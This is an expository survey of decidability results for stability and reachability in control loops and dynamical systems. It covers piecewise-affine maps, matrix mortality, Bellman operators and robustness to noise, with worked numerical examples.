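Löfberg leaves open whether stability is undecidable for plants with a few states and a single input, or for constraints of a fixed simple form. The three-state construction uses six inputs and constraints that mix states and inputs, and the number of constraints grows with the size of the Turing machine.

Its method does not carry over, as a simple case shows. Suppose the horizon is one and the only constraint is that a single input u lies in [−1, 1]. For a given x, the objective is a parabola in u with its minimum at u = k·x. The best input is therefore σ(k·x), and the closed loop has at most three affine pieces, however many state variables there are. With few state variables, the Turing machine would have to be encoded in a handful of coefficients. Longer horizons give more pieces, but all of them come from the same few matrices.

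Detailleur and colleagues note that deciding asymptotic stability is in general NP-hard, even when the controller is a network with a single neuron. A fast algorithm for all such control loops is therefore unlikely, but a slow one may exist.

### Designs that are stable by construction

An engineer who is free to choose the controller can avoid the decision problem. Without constraints, linear predictive control gives a linear closed loop, whose eigenvalues determine stability. With constraints, the standard approach adds three elements to the optimisation problem: a terminal set around the origin in which every plan must end, a simple controller that would keep the state in this set, and a terminal cost that would decrease by at least the running cost |x|² + |u|² at each step under this controller.

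These ingredients are easy to find for the plant x⁺ = 2Ax + u. The cube can serve as the terminal set, and u = −2Ax as the simple controller, since it takes every state to 0 at once. For the terminal cost, replace |x⁺|² with (x⁺)ᵀPx⁺, where P = I + 4AᵀA. Let J(x) be the lowest total cost from x. At the next state x⁺, the input −2Ax⁺ is available and leads to 0, at a total cost of |x⁺|² + 4|Ax⁺|² = (x⁺)ᵀPx⁺. Hence

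J(x⁺) ≤ (x⁺)ᵀPx⁺ = J(x) − |x|² − |u|²,

so J is a Lyapunov function and the loop is stable for every matrix A. In the scalar example P is 10, and the loop becomes x⁺ = σ(3x/11). The same plants with the same constraints are thus undecidable with unit weights and always stable with this heavier terminal weight.

When the input is limited, stability from every starting state may be impossible. For example, if |u| ≤ 1, no controller can bring the plant x⁺ = 3x + u back from a state above 1/2, because even u = −1 makes the next state larger than the current one. Designers then look for a region of starting states from which the loop is certain to converge.

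Terminal ingredients can be hard to find for nonlinear plants. In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) avoid them by planning N + M steps ahead and multiplying the cost of the last M steps by a factor λ. Let V(x) be the lowest cost of M steps from x, and let Ω be the set of states with V(x) ≤ β. They assume that, at every state in Ω, a controller that plans only M steps reduces V by at least α times the running cost. If λ ≥ 1/α, then λV falls by at least the full running cost and can replace the terminal cost. For the plant x⁺ = 3x + u and M = 3, α is about 0.91 near the origin, so λ = 1.1 is enough.

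No constraint requires the plan to be in Ω after N steps, but Perez and colleagues show that if the optimal plan is outside Ω at that point, it was outside at every earlier step too. If each step outside Ω costs at least d, such a plan costs more than Nd + λβ. So from every start whose optimal cost is at most Nd + λβ, the plan reaches Ω and the loop converges to the origin. This certified region grows with λ.

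Neural controllers can also be stable by construction. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple controller that already stabilises the plant and an observer that predicts each measurement. A neural network receives the difference between the measurement and the prediction, and adds a correction to the simple controller's command. For a linear plant with an exact model, this difference does not depend on the correction, because the observer receives the corrected command and includes its effect in the prediction. The network's output therefore does not affect its input, and the whole loop is stable if the network is. The paper uses a type of recurrent network that is stable for all values of its parameters, so training can change them freely.

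For nonlinear plants, the design guarantees that any two trajectories approach each other at an exponential rate. This guarantee can fail when the sensors show only part of the plant's state and unknown disturbances also act on it. In that case, the design still guarantees a bounded response to the disturbances. It requires a stabilising controller and an observer to start from, and it does not help check an ordinary network that has already been trained.

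### Polynomial differential equations

Stability is also undecidable for some smooth systems in continuous time. In 1976 Vladimir Arnold asked whether an algorithm can decide if the origin is stable for a differential equation ẋ = f(x), where f consists of polynomials of a fixed degree with rational coefficients. He later conjectured that no such algorithm exists for some sufficiently high degree and dimension. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved this for Lyapunov stability, which requires only that trajectories starting near the origin stay near it. The proof restarts a counter machine with a growing limit on its steps, much like the mortality proof of Blondel and colleagues, and keeps the effect of meaningless starting states bounded. Korda obtained the proof with the AI systems ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and a formalisation in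 the proof assistant Lean confirms the main theorem. Five variables are enough for undecidability, and the cases of three and four are open. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* proves the corresponding theorem for global asymptotic stability of homogeneous fields, in which all terms have the same degree. The theorem holds for every odd degree from 3 upwards and all sufficiently large dimensions. It was generated by another AI system, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and also has a Lean proof. As with saturated-linear systems, a search can confirm global asymptotic stability whenever it holds, because every stable homogeneous field has a Lyapunov function of a known algebraic form.

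## One-dimensional maps and planar flows

The Turing machine in the plane uses one coordinate for each half of its tape. On a line there is only one coordinate, and nobody has managed to fit the machine into it with affine pieces. The smallest unsolved case is this loop with rational constants:

```
x := s
while x ≠ t:
    if x < c:  x := a₁·x + b₁
    else:      x := a₂·x + b₂
```

The one-dimensional reachability problem is to decide whether repeatedly applying a piecewise-affine map on the line takes a point s to a point t. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon left this problem open in 1994 when they proved reachability undecidable in the plane. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (Varonka and Watanabe, 2025) still describes it as open, even for maps with two pieces.

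### Why the planar proof fails

An affine piece on the line has a single slope, which moves all the digits of a number in the same direction. It therefore cannot update a tape whose two halves are interleaved in the digits of one number, 0.a₀b₀a₁b₁…, where the a's are the right half and the b's the left half. When the head moves right, a₀ disappears, the other a's move forward and the b's move back to make room for a new symbol. In the plane, each half has its own coordinate, so the digits of one can move forward while those of the other move back.

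Minsky's encoding of two counters k and l as 2ᵏ3ˡ avoids this problem, because every update multiplies or divides by 2 or 3, which is affine. For example, multiplying by 3/2 moves one unit from k to l, so two steps take 12 = 2²·3 to 18 and then to 27. But the map can no longer test whether a counter is zero. k is zero exactly when the number is odd, and odd and even numbers alternate along the line, so finitely many intervals cannot separate them.

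These two encodings fail, but a cleverer one may exist. Their failure explains why reachability becomes undecidable again as soon as the map has another way to read the encoded data.

### Reading by remainders or by division

The Collatz map halves even numbers and sends each odd n to (3n + 1)/2, so its pieces are remainder classes instead of intervals. *Non-Definability of Reachability in Büchi Arithmetic* (Dhiman and Pandey, 2026) recounts that Conway showed in 1972 that maps of this general kind can run any program, and that Kurtz and Simon later proved a version of the problem Π⁰₂-complete. Those theorems concern the whole family of maps. Dhiman and Pandey's own result applies to single maps, including the Collatz map, for which they prove that no finite automaton reading x and z in base 3 can recognise the pairs where the trajectory of x reaches z. They could use such an automaton to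 build one that recognises the powers of 2 in base 3, which a theorem of Cobham rules out. An automaton does exist for any fixed number of steps, as in the search procedure for neural control loops, but none covers all numbers of steps at once. Some other algorithm might still decide reachability for the Collatz map.

Division gives a map on intervals a way to test for oddness. Kurganskyy, Potapov and Sancho Caparrini, in *Reachability problems in low-dimensional iterative maps*, prove that reachability is undecidable on the line when the pieces are quotients of polynomials of degree at most 2. For a machine with fewer than ten states, they encode state s and counters k and l as

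x = (s + 1/(2ᵏ⁺¹3ˡ⁺¹))/10.

To test k, the map sends x to x + 1/(2(10x − s)). The added term is the whole number 2ᵏ3ˡ⁺¹, so the digits after the decimal point don't change. The map then subtracts 2 until the result is below 3. With s = 3, k = 1 and l = 0, x is 0.30833…, which becomes 6.30833…, then 4.30833… and 2.30833…. The result is above 2, so k is not zero. The whole-number part serves as a copy of the memory, and the test can use up this copy without changing the original. An affine piece cannot make such a copy, so any test it performs alters the original.

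Kurganskyy and colleagues listed two intermediate problems as open. Both use fractional-linear formulas (az + b)/(cz + d). In one, the interval containing z determines which formula applies. In the other, the question is whether any sequence of the formulas takes one given number to another.

### Two-by-two matrices

Quartz and colleagues answered the any-order question in October 2026 with a theorem on matrix mortality. A 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) sends the vector (z, 1) to (az + b, cz + d), which is a multiple of ((az + b)/(cz + d), 1). Multiplying matrices therefore composes fractional-linear maps, and the whole state of the computation is one rational number. Quartz and colleagues construct 5,798 invertible matrices and a starting number s such that no algorithm can decide, given t, whether some product of the matrices takes s to t. They add a rank-one matrix R that sends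 every vector to a multiple of (s, 1) and sends (t, 1) to zero. If a product W takes s to t, then RWR = 0, and they show that zero products arise only in this way.

Since the matrices may come in any order, the construction has to make wrong orders harmless. It stores a counter value n as the number whose digits in a prime base p, starting from the lowest, endlessly repeat n zeros and a 1. For p = 7 and n = 1, the digits 0, 1, 0, 1, … stand for 7 + 7³ + 7⁵ + …, and the usual formula for a geometric series assigns this the value 7/(1 − 49) = −7/48. Deleting the lowest digit e replaces z with (z − e)/7. Deleting 0 gives −1/48, and deleting 1 then gives −7/48 again, so the matrices can read the counter without losing it. But if a product deletes 1 first, it gets −55/336. No later matrix removes the factor of 7 from the denominator, so this product can never reach the code of a configuration.

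This does not settle the question for piecewise-affine maps. In those maps, the position of x determines which formula applies next, whereas the matrix problem requires only that some suitable order of matrices exists. The suitable matrix depends on the remainder of z modulo p, and dividing the line into intervals cannot separate numbers by remainder, just as it cannot separate odd numbers from even ones. The matrix construction also needs formulas that are not affine. Deleting digits is affine, but it does not change the length of the repeating block. To increase the counter, the construction uses the map z → z/(1 − p(p − 1)z).

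### Injective maps with two intervals

Ghahremani, Kelmendi and Ouaknine (2023), in *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps*, proved that reachability is decidable for all injective piecewise-affine maps of [0, 1) with two intervals. A map is injective if it never sends two different points to the same point.

Their opening example sends x to (2x + 2)/3 when x < 1/2 and to (4x − 2)/3 otherwise. The trajectory of 0 begins

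0, 2/3, 2/9, 22/27, 34/81, …

and looks irregular. In terms of y = 2 − x it becomes

2, 4/3, 16/9, 32/27, 128/81, …

Every step multiplies y by 4/3, then halves the result if it exceeds 2. After n steps y has therefore been multiplied by 2ᵏ/3ⁿ, where k is the one integer that keeps y above 1 and at most 2. So s reaches t exactly when

(2 − t)/(2 − s) = 2ᵏ/3ⁿ for some n ≥ 0 and some integer k,

and factorising the left side into primes answers the question. For s = 0 and t = 1/2 the left side is 3/4. This has a 3 in the numerator, so the trajectory of 0 never reaches 1/2. It does come arbitrarily close, because the base-2 logarithm of y moves around a circle in steps of log₂(4/3), which is irrational.

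The same idea works whenever the map is also surjective, has two positive slopes and swaps the order of the two intervals, so that it sends [0, c) onto [d, 1) and [c, 1) onto [0, d). If c + d = 1, the map is a rotation of the circle. Otherwise we can assume c + d < 1, reflecting the interval if necessary, and set α = (1 − c − d)/(cd). Each step then multiplies 1 + αx by 1 + αd, and divides the result by 1 + α if it is at least 1 + α. Ghahremani and colleagues took this change of coordinates from Boshernitzan, who had used it to find rational maps with dense trajectories.

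If the map misses part of the interval, at least one slope is below 1 and the trajectories contract. After trimming, the only gap left is in the middle. Laurent and Nogueira had shown that such a map with rational coefficients has exactly one cycle, which all other trajectories approach. For example, let f(x) = x/2 + 3/4 for x < 1/2 and f(x) = x/2 − 1/4 otherwise. The cycle is 1/6, 5/6. After n steps, the image of [0, 1) is two intervals of length 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, each containing one point of the cycle. By the fourth step these intervals have length 1/32, and the target 1/5 is 1/30 away from 1/6, so no trajectory can be at 1/5 from then on. The trajectory of 0 begins 0, 3/4, 1/8, 13/16, so it never reaches 1/5.

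In general the algorithm must first find the length of the cycle. It tries fractions p/q until two explicit inequalities hold, and a theorem about transcendental numbers guarantees that this search ends. The remaining cases are easier. If the image of the left interval lies to the left of the image of the right interval, a trajectory never returns to an interval it has left. Combining several steps into one reduces maps with a negative slope to similarly simple ones.

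Even for this class, a small change to the question makes it very hard. Ghahremani and colleagues consider a target that shrinks with time and ask whether n·fⁿ(s) < c for some n. An algorithm that decides this would compute how well fractions approximate certain numbers built from logarithms, and number theorists know almost nothing about these numbers.

### Watching the denominator

Complete maps are the opposite extreme from injective maps. Each interval maps onto all of [0, 1), so with two intervals every point has two predecessors. Kurganskyy and Potapov (2015) showed in *Reachability problems for PAMs* that reachability is decidable for complete maps with two intervals. They published a version with Olivier Bournez in 2018.

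Consider the complete map that sends x to 3x when x < 1/3 and to (3x − 1)/2 otherwise. The trajectory of 1/2 is

1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 5/8, 7/16, 5/32, …

No slope has an even numerator, so once the denominator is even, nothing can cancel its factors of 2. Once the denominator is 16, the target 3/8 is unreachable.

The method works for any number of intervals, as long as no prime divides the numerator of one slope and the denominator of another. Under this condition, either a trajectory's denominators stay bounded, so it can visit only finitely many fractions and must repeat, or some prime power in the denominator grows larger than any in the target and never comes back down. Complete maps with two intervals always satisfy the condition. If the border is at m/n in lowest terms, the slopes are ±n/m and ±n/(n − m), and no prime divides two of the numbers n, m and n − m.

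The injective example above, with slopes 2/3 and 4/3, also satisfies it. Slopes of 2 and 1/2 do not, because the denominator can then rise and fall again.

### Numbers in base 5/2

One reason to think that the general problem is difficult comes from a question about sums. Given rational numbers a, b and t and a discount factor λ between 0 and 1, is there an infinite sequence w₀, w₁, w₂, … of a's and b's with

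w₀ + λw₁ + λ²w₂ + … = t?

Boker, Henzinger and Otop (2025), in *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, show that rescaling turns this into the question of whether a given number has an expansion in base β = 1/λ that uses only the digits 0 and 1. If β is at most 2, every number in the possible range has one. If β is a whole number, the expansion of a rational number eventually repeats, so a computer can check it. Neither argument covers values of β above 2 that aren't whole numbers, such as 5/2.

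The procedure for finding a number's digits in base 5/2 starts by multiplying the number by 5/2. If the result is at least 1, the first digit is 1 and the remainder is the result minus 1. Otherwise the digit is 0 and the remainder is the result itself. Repeating this on each remainder gives the later digits. If a remainder exceeds 2/3, the number has no expansion with digits 0 and 1, because the largest such expansion, 0.111…, equals 2/3. Starting from 10/21, the remainders are 4/21 and then 10/21 again, so the expansion is 0.101010…. Starting from 1/2, the remainders are 1/4, 5/8, 9/16, 13/32, 1/64 and so on. The twelfth is about 0.787, which exceeds 2/3, so the answer for 1/2 is "no".

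But a trajectory of remainders might continue forever without repeating or exceeding 2/3. The answer would then be "yes", and this search would never establish it. Boker and colleagues can decide whether a repeating expansion exists. No one knows whether a rational number can have a non-repeating expansion with digits 0 and 1, even for base 5/2.

The remainders already follow a one-dimensional piecewise-affine map. Boker and colleagues add pieces that take every remainder above 2/3 to 1. For the starting value 1/3, the first remainder is 5/6, which is above 2/3. The new pieces multiply it by 15, giving 12.5, and subtract 1 repeatedly until 1.5 is left. They then double this to 3 and subtract again to reach 1. So the trajectory reaches 1 exactly when the number has no expansion of the required kind, and an algorithm for one-dimensional reachability would solve the target discounted-sum problem.

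The denominator method fails for this map because the slope 5/2 puts factors of 2 into the denominator and the doubling piece removes them. Without the added pieces, all slopes are 5/2, and the method can decide whether a remainder ever equals a given number but not whether one ever lands in the interval above 2/3.

The problem also has a geometric form. The middle-fifth Cantor set is what remains of [0, 1] after removing its open middle fifth, then the open middle fifth of each remaining interval, and so on forever. Each round leaves intervals 2/5 as long as those before, so enlarging the part of the set in [0, 2/5] or [3/5, 1] by a factor of 5/2 gives the whole set. Boker and colleagues prove that t belongs to the set exactly when 2t/3 has an expansion in base 5/2 with digits 0 and 1. Since 10/21 has such an expansion, 5/7 belongs to the set. Enlarging confirms this, because stretching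 [3/5, 1] to [0, 1] moves 5/7 to 2/7, and stretching [0, 2/5] to [0, 1] moves 2/7 back to 5/7, so the point is never removed. For t = 3/4, 2t/3 is 1/2, and t is removed in the twelfth round. No known algorithm decides membership for every rational number, although membership in the usual middle-thirds Cantor set is easy to decide.

Kurganskyy and Potapov conjectured, partly from simulations, that if all slopes of a map exceed 1, the trajectory of every rational point is either finite or dense. A proof of the conjecture would have solved the digit problem, because a dense trajectory eventually enters the forbidden interval. Ghahremani and colleagues found a counterexample. The maps that produce digits might still behave as conjectured, but a proof would have to use a property specific to those maps.

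### Flows in the plane

A continuous-time system with piecewise-constant derivatives divides space into finitely many polyhedral regions and assigns a fixed velocity to each, so its trajectories are broken lines that bend only at borders between regions. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli proved in 1995 that reachability for these systems is decidable in the plane and undecidable in three dimensions.

In a small example, the four quadrants of the plane have constant velocities (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 2), counting anticlockwise from the upper right. A particle that starts at (1, 0) passes through (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) and returns to the positive horizontal axis at (1/2, 0). Each further turn halves its distance from the origin, so the particle crosses this axis at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and never at 1/3.

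Every planar trajectory that keeps returning to a border is similarly orderly. The velocity at a point depends only on the point, so two trajectories that meet continue together, and a trajectory cannot cross itself. Suppose a trajectory crosses a border at A and later, in the same direction, at B. The path from A to B and the piece of border between them form a closed loop. After B, the trajectory stays on one side of this loop, because it cannot cross its earlier path and the flow through the piece of border runs only in the other direction. Its next crossing must therefore lie beyond B. Successive crossings thus always move the same way along the border, and the trajectory spirals inwards or outwards. It eventually visits the borders in a fixed repeating order. One full turn is then an affine map x → ax + b, and an algorithm can calculate where repeating this map leads.

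In three dimensions, a closed loop no longer separates an inside from an outside, and a trajectory can pass over its earlier path without touching it. A flat cross-section also has two coordinates, which can encode the two halves of a Turing machine's tape. The flow can then carry out one step of the machine between successive returns to the cross-section.

The decisive condition in the plane is that paths cannot cross. Kurganskyy and colleagues study a particle that moves in a straight line until it hits one of finitely many line segments, then continues in a direction attached to that segment. Paths can cross in this system because particles coming from different segments can pass through the same point in different directions. These systems, called pseudo-billiards, and one-dimensional piecewise-affine maps can simulate each other. Simulating a map with N pieces, of which R have a negative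 slope, takes at most 2N + R segments. Reachability for pseudo-billiards is therefore equivalent to the open reachability problem for one-dimensional maps.

### Bellman operators

For discrete maps of the plane, decidability requires a restriction on the map itself. Varonka and Watanabe found one in the theory of Markov decision processes, which model an agent whose actions have random outcomes. Suppose xᵢ is an estimate of the agent's best chance of reaching a goal from situation i. A Bellman operator improves all the estimates at once. It replaces each xᵢ by the maximum, over the available actions, of the chance that the action predicts from the current estimates. One of their examples is

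x₁′ = x₂/2 + 1/3, x₂′ = max(x₁/2 + 1/2, x₁/4 + x₂/4 + 1/2).

This is a continuous piecewise-affine map of the unit square. Starting from (0, 0), it gives (1/3, 1/2), then (7/12, 17/24), and the estimates approach the fixed point (4/5, 14/15). Varonka and Watanabe assume that the agent cannot stay forever in a group of undecided situations, which guarantees a unique fixed point to which every trajectory converges.

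If the target is any point other than the fixed point, reachability is easy to decide in every dimension. The largest error among the estimates never increases, so the search can stop once the trajectory is closer to the fixed point than the target is. The hard case is deciding whether a trajectory reaches the fixed point exactly or only approaches it. Varonka and Watanabe solve this in every dimension when the initial estimates are all too high or all too low. In two dimensions, that leaves starts with one estimate too high and the other too low. They prove that once such a trajectory is close enough to the fixed point, it never reaches it if the errors still have opposite signs two steps later. Otherwise, the earlier method applies. Reachability is therefore decidable for Bellman operators in the plane, whether the agent maximises or minimises its chance.

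The planar Turing machine is not in this class, because reading a digit stretches distances, and a Bellman operator never increases the largest difference between two sets of estimates. A Bellman operator also preserves order, since raising an estimate never lowers the result. Order preservation makes the analogue of mortality, whether every start reaches a given target, decidable in all dimensions. It is enough to test the starts where all estimates are 0 and where all are 1, because every other trajectory stays between these two. Whether reachability is decidable remains open in three or more dimensions when the target is the fixed point and some initial estimates are too high while others are too low.

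## Maps with noise

Most of the undecidability proofs so far store an unlimited tape in the digits of one or two bounded numbers, but physical sensors and motors have limited precision. Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, describe a folklore conjecture that undecidability in hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching, comes only from exact arithmetic. They made the conjecture precise for several kinds of system, including piecewise-affine maps, and found that it is only partly right.

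### How fast errors grow

With base-4 digits, each move of the head multiplies the error in one of the two coordinates by 4. An error of 10⁻¹⁶, about the rounding error of a double-precision number, grows to 0.45 after 26 moves in the same direction and to 1.8 after 27, by which point the coordinate contains no information about the tape.

The same move divides the other coordinate and its error by 4, and a move back reverses both effects. The size of the error therefore depends mainly on how far the head travels. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, proves that if the head stays within k squares and each step adds an error of at most ε, the error after t steps is at most (t + 1)·4ᵏ·ε. For ten squares and ε = 10⁻¹⁶, the error stays below 1/16 for 500 million steps, which is small enough to read every symbol correctly. A long computation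 therefore tolerates rounding if it uses only a short stretch of tape, but rounding corrupts even a short computation if the head keeps moving along the tape.

### Reachability under vanishing noise

In an ε-perturbed trajectory of a map f, each step has an error smaller than ε, so |xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ)| < ε for all t, where |·| is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. Any errors within this bound are allowed, so the noise is worst-case rather than random. A target y is reachable from x with noise ε if some ε-perturbed trajectory leads from x to y, and reachable under vanishing noise if this holds for every ε > 0. The map f is robust if, from every starting point, the targets reachable under vanishing noise are the same as those reachable without noise.

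The two notions can differ even for very simple maps of the interval [−1, 1].

| Map | Start | Target | Reachable exactly | Reachable under vanishing noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x → x/2 | 1 | 1/3 | no | no |
| x → x/2 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| x → x | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| x → ReLU(x/2 − 1/4) | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |

Repeated halving never takes 1 to 0, but after enough steps the state is smaller than ε, and an error can move it to 0. Halving is therefore not robust, although it is globally asymptotically stable. The identity map is not robust either, because errors of just under ε can add up to any distance.

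The last map is robust. Its values are at most 1/4, so with noise ε < 1/4 the state is below 1/2 after one step. The map sends every state below 1/2 to 0, so from the second step on the state stays within ε of 0. As ε shrinks to 0, only the start x, its image f(x) and 0 remain reachable, and the map reaches exactly these points without noise.

A finite proof shows that small noise does not make the target 1/3 in the first row reachable. Take ε = 1/24 and let S consist of the point 1, the interval [11/24, 13/24] and the interval [−1, 5/16]. Halving any point of S and adding an error below 1/24 gives another point of S. The starting point 1 is in S and 1/3 is not, so no perturbed trajectory from 1 reaches 1/3. In *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, Blanc and Bournez (2023) prove that a map is robust exactly when every target is either reachable or excluded by such a set for some ε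 > 0.

### Noise reverses the halting problem

Asarin and Bouajjani first add noise to Turing machines. In the n-perturbed version of a machine, any symbol more than n squares from the head can change before each step. In the planar encoding, this corresponds to changes of about 4⁻ⁿ in the coordinates. Only the state and the contents of the 2n + 1 squares around the head then matter, and these have finitely many combinations. An algorithm can therefore decide whether the perturbed machine can accept a given input.

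But the question remains undecidable for vanishing noise. Let M be a machine that moves arbitrarily far along its tape whenever it does not halt. The machine M′ is M with a new symbol #, except that M′ accepts when it reads # and rejects where M would halt. If M halts, it visits only finitely many squares, so M′ rejects when noise affects only the squares beyond them. If M runs forever, noise can write # just outside the squares protected from noise, and the head eventually reaches it. So M′ can accept its input under every amount of noise exactly when M never halts on that input.

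For piecewise-affine maps, a third coordinate h has the same effect. It starts at 2, while the first two coordinates simulate M. The map leaves h unchanged while h > 1 and sends every state with h ≤ 1 to the origin. The map is undefined near the point that encodes M's halting configuration, so a trajectory that gets there ends. Without noise, h stays at 2 and no such trajectory reaches the origin. With noise, h can drift down by almost ε per step, like a state of the identity map. For ε = 0.01, it takes 101 steps to fall from 2 to 1. If M runs forever, h can reach 1 however small ε is, but if M halts and ε is small enough, the trajectory ends before h can reach 1. The origin is therefore reachable under vanishing noise exactly when M never halts.

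Exact reachability is semi-decidable, whereas reachability under vanishing noise is co-semi-decidable, meaning that a search can confirm every case in which the target is unreachable under such noise. The construction with h shows that no search can confirm every case in which the target is reachable under such noise.

Noise makes some questions about linear maps easier. Karimov and colleagues report that an algorithm can decide whether a linear map reaches a given hyperplane or half-space under vanishing noise, although both questions are open for exact trajectories. A rotation of the plane helps show why. Under vanishing noise, every point is reachable from every other, because a trajectory can make up the remaining difference in n equal parts over n steps, with each part arbitrarily small for large n, so it no longer matters whether the exact trajectory ever hits the target. But deciding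 whether, for every ε > 0, a perturbed trajectory can stay in a closed half-space forever is still equivalent to an open problem about exact trajectories.

### Two searches, one of which must halt

The search that confirms "no" answers replaces the map with a finite graph. Asarin and Bouajjani divide the bounded region X into cubes of side δ and draw an arrow from one cube to another if the map takes some point of the first to within δ of the second. Every trajectory with noise δ follows a path of arrows. Conversely, every path comes from a trajectory with noise Cδ, where C depends only on the dimension and on how much the map stretches distances. So if trajectories with some positive amount of noise cannot reach the target, no path leads from the start's cube to the target's cube for small enough δ. The search tries δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and stops when it finds no path.

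The second half of this argument assumes that points in the same cube have nearby images. This assumption fails if the map jumps inside the cube, but cutting the cubes along the borders of the regions repairs the argument, because the map is then affine on each piece. Blanc and Bournez found another step of the 2001 proof ambiguous and gave their own version for Lipschitz maps, which multiply distances by at most some constant L.

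Reachability is decidable for robust maps on bounded regions, because one can follow the exact trajectory and search the graphs in parallel. If the target is reachable, the trajectory eventually hits it. If the target is unreachable, then by robustness it remains unreachable under some positive amount of noise, so the graph search halts.

Both searches give correct answers whether or not the map is robust, since a target found on the trajectory is reachable and a missing path proves that the target is unreachable. Robustness only guarantees that one of the searches will halt. For the halving map, one search halts when the target is 1/3, but both run forever when the target is 0.

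No algorithm can decide whether a map is robust, even if the map is continuous and three-dimensional. Robustness here refers to all starting points, including irrational ones. The mortality proof constructs a map F from a Turing machine M. If M is mortal, F is nilpotent and zero near the origin, so it is robust for the same reason as the ReLU example. Otherwise, F has a trajectory that keeps z = 1 forever, but a single error that lowers z sends the trajectory to the origin, so F is not robust. An algorithm that recognised robust maps would therefore decide mortality. Asarin and Bouajjani suggested looking for conditions on a system's description that guarantee robustness.

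### How much memory the decision needs

A map is polynomially robust if, for some polynomial q, noise of size 2⁻ᵠ⁽ⁿ⁾ never changes the answer to a reachability question whose start and target have descriptions of length up to n. Blanc and Bournez prove that reachability for such a map f is in PSPACE if X is a closed box with rational corners and f is Lipschitz and computable in polynomial time.

The algorithm searches the graph for one suitable δ. For noise 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a planar map with L = 4, cells of size 2⁻¹⁰⁴ are enough. The unit square has about 2²⁰⁸ such cells, far too many to store, but the name of a single cell takes only 208 bits. To check whether a path of at most 2ʲ arrows leads from one cell to another, the algorithm tries every cell as the midpoint and checks the two halves in turn, using the same memory for both. This requires a few cell names for each of 208 levels, or less than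 20 kilobytes. The search is still impractically slow, because there are more than 10⁶² midpoints to try at every level.

Blanc proves that the problem is also PSPACE-hard, and therefore PSPACE-complete. The proof encodes a Turing machine that uses at most k squares of tape. Any two of its configurations have codes at least 4⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ apart, so small enough errors cannot turn one into another. But if the machine idled forever, it would leave its tape coordinates unchanged, and noise could slowly rewrite them. Blanc therefore adds a clock that forces the machine to halt. Once it halts, the map divides both tape coordinates by 4 at each step, which keeps the errors small.

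Such a system tolerates noise of 2⁻ᵠ with q = 9k + 2c + ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 3, where k is the number of tape squares, m is the number of states and c is a constant. For k = 10, m = 8 and c = 2, this gives the 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the example above. Each further square requires nine more binary digits of precision. An unlimited tape would need unlimited precision, which is why the undecidability disappears while the hardness remains. Blanc's theorem concerns smooth maps built with tanh, but the paper notes that the proof also covers piecewise-affine maps, for which Blanc and Bournez had already outlined a reduction.

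In this sense, precision corresponds to memory. Blanc and Bournez find that a trajectory's length similarly corresponds to computing time. If only trajectories of polynomial length matter, the same approach gives P instead of PSPACE.

### Why the region must be bounded

On an unbounded region, a grid has infinitely many cells, so the search through graphs no longer works. Blanc and Bournez note that another family of finite graphs with the same two properties would be enough, but a computable one does not always exist.

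On an unbounded region, a plain counter fails under noise even though neighbouring values are a full unit apart, because errors of up to ε per step can move it by 1/2 in little more than 1/(2ε) steps. The counter-based controllers of Schilling and Zimmermann have the same weakness. Adding a fourth coordinate lets the simulation tolerate noise up to a fixed size at every step, however long it runs.

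Let a scale s start at 1 and double at every step, and store the counters a and b as A = as and B = bs. Adding 1 to a becomes the linear map

(A, B, s) → (2A + 2s, 2B, 2s),

and the test for zero becomes A < s/2. The instruction number is a separate coordinate, which the map sets afresh at each step, so its errors do not build up. An error of ε at step t changes the ratio A/s by at most about (a + 1)ε/2ᵗ. If both counters start at zero, a is at most t, and these changes add up to less than 4ε. With ε = 1/20, the ratio therefore always stays within 1/5 of the true counter, and the map never takes the wrong branch. The trajectory reaches the halting region with noise 1/20 exactly when it does so without noise, which is when the program halts. So on an unbounded region, reachability stays undecidable even for piecewise-affine maps whose answers do not change under a fixed amount of noise.

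Smooth maps can do this without a growing scale. For example, the function x − sin(2πx)/(2π) moves numbers near a whole number closer to it, which finitely many affine pieces cannot do along the whole line. *Robust Simulations of Turing Machines with Analytic Maps and Flows*, by Graça, Campagnolo and Buescu, constructs analytic maps that simulate Turing machines despite errors. The slides *Continuous robust simulation of Turing machines on low-dimensional dynamical systems* (2023) describe a three-dimensional version in which triples of whole numbers encode the configurations. Graça and Zhong (2021) showed in *Analytic one-dimensional maps and two-dimensional ordinary differential equations* that one dimension is enough.

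Without the Lipschitz condition, the value of f at one point of a cell gives no information about its values elsewhere in the cell, so there may be no way to compute the arrows.

### What noise does for a verifier

Real machines have bounded states and noise that does not vanish. If we fix a noise level ε, we no longer need to know whether the map is robust. A single graph with δ = ε/C always gives one of two answers. If it has no path, the target is unreachable even with noise δ. If it has a path, the target is reachable with noise ε. When both statements are true, the graph may give either answer. This resembles the tolerance for tanh networks, but it needs no limit on the number of steps.

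Gao, Kong and Clarke (2018), in *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, treat stability in the same way. Their algorithms may return either "stable" or "unstable under perturbations of size δ". This problem is decidable for a wide range of differential equations when both the time and the region are bounded, but remains undecidable without these bounds.

In *Robust undecidability of timed and hybrid systems*, Henzinger and Raskin (2000) perturb whole trajectories, and reachability remains undecidable for their systems. Asarin and Bouajjani remark that this small difference in the definition of noise drastically changes the outcome.

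So the objection is right that, on a bounded region, a fixed amount of noise rules out simulating a universal machine, since only finitely many cells can be told apart. But verification can still be impractical. With ε = 0.001 and L = 4, cells of width 0.0001 are small enough. A computer can search the 10⁸ cells in a unit square, but not the 10⁴⁰ in a ten-dimensional unit cube.

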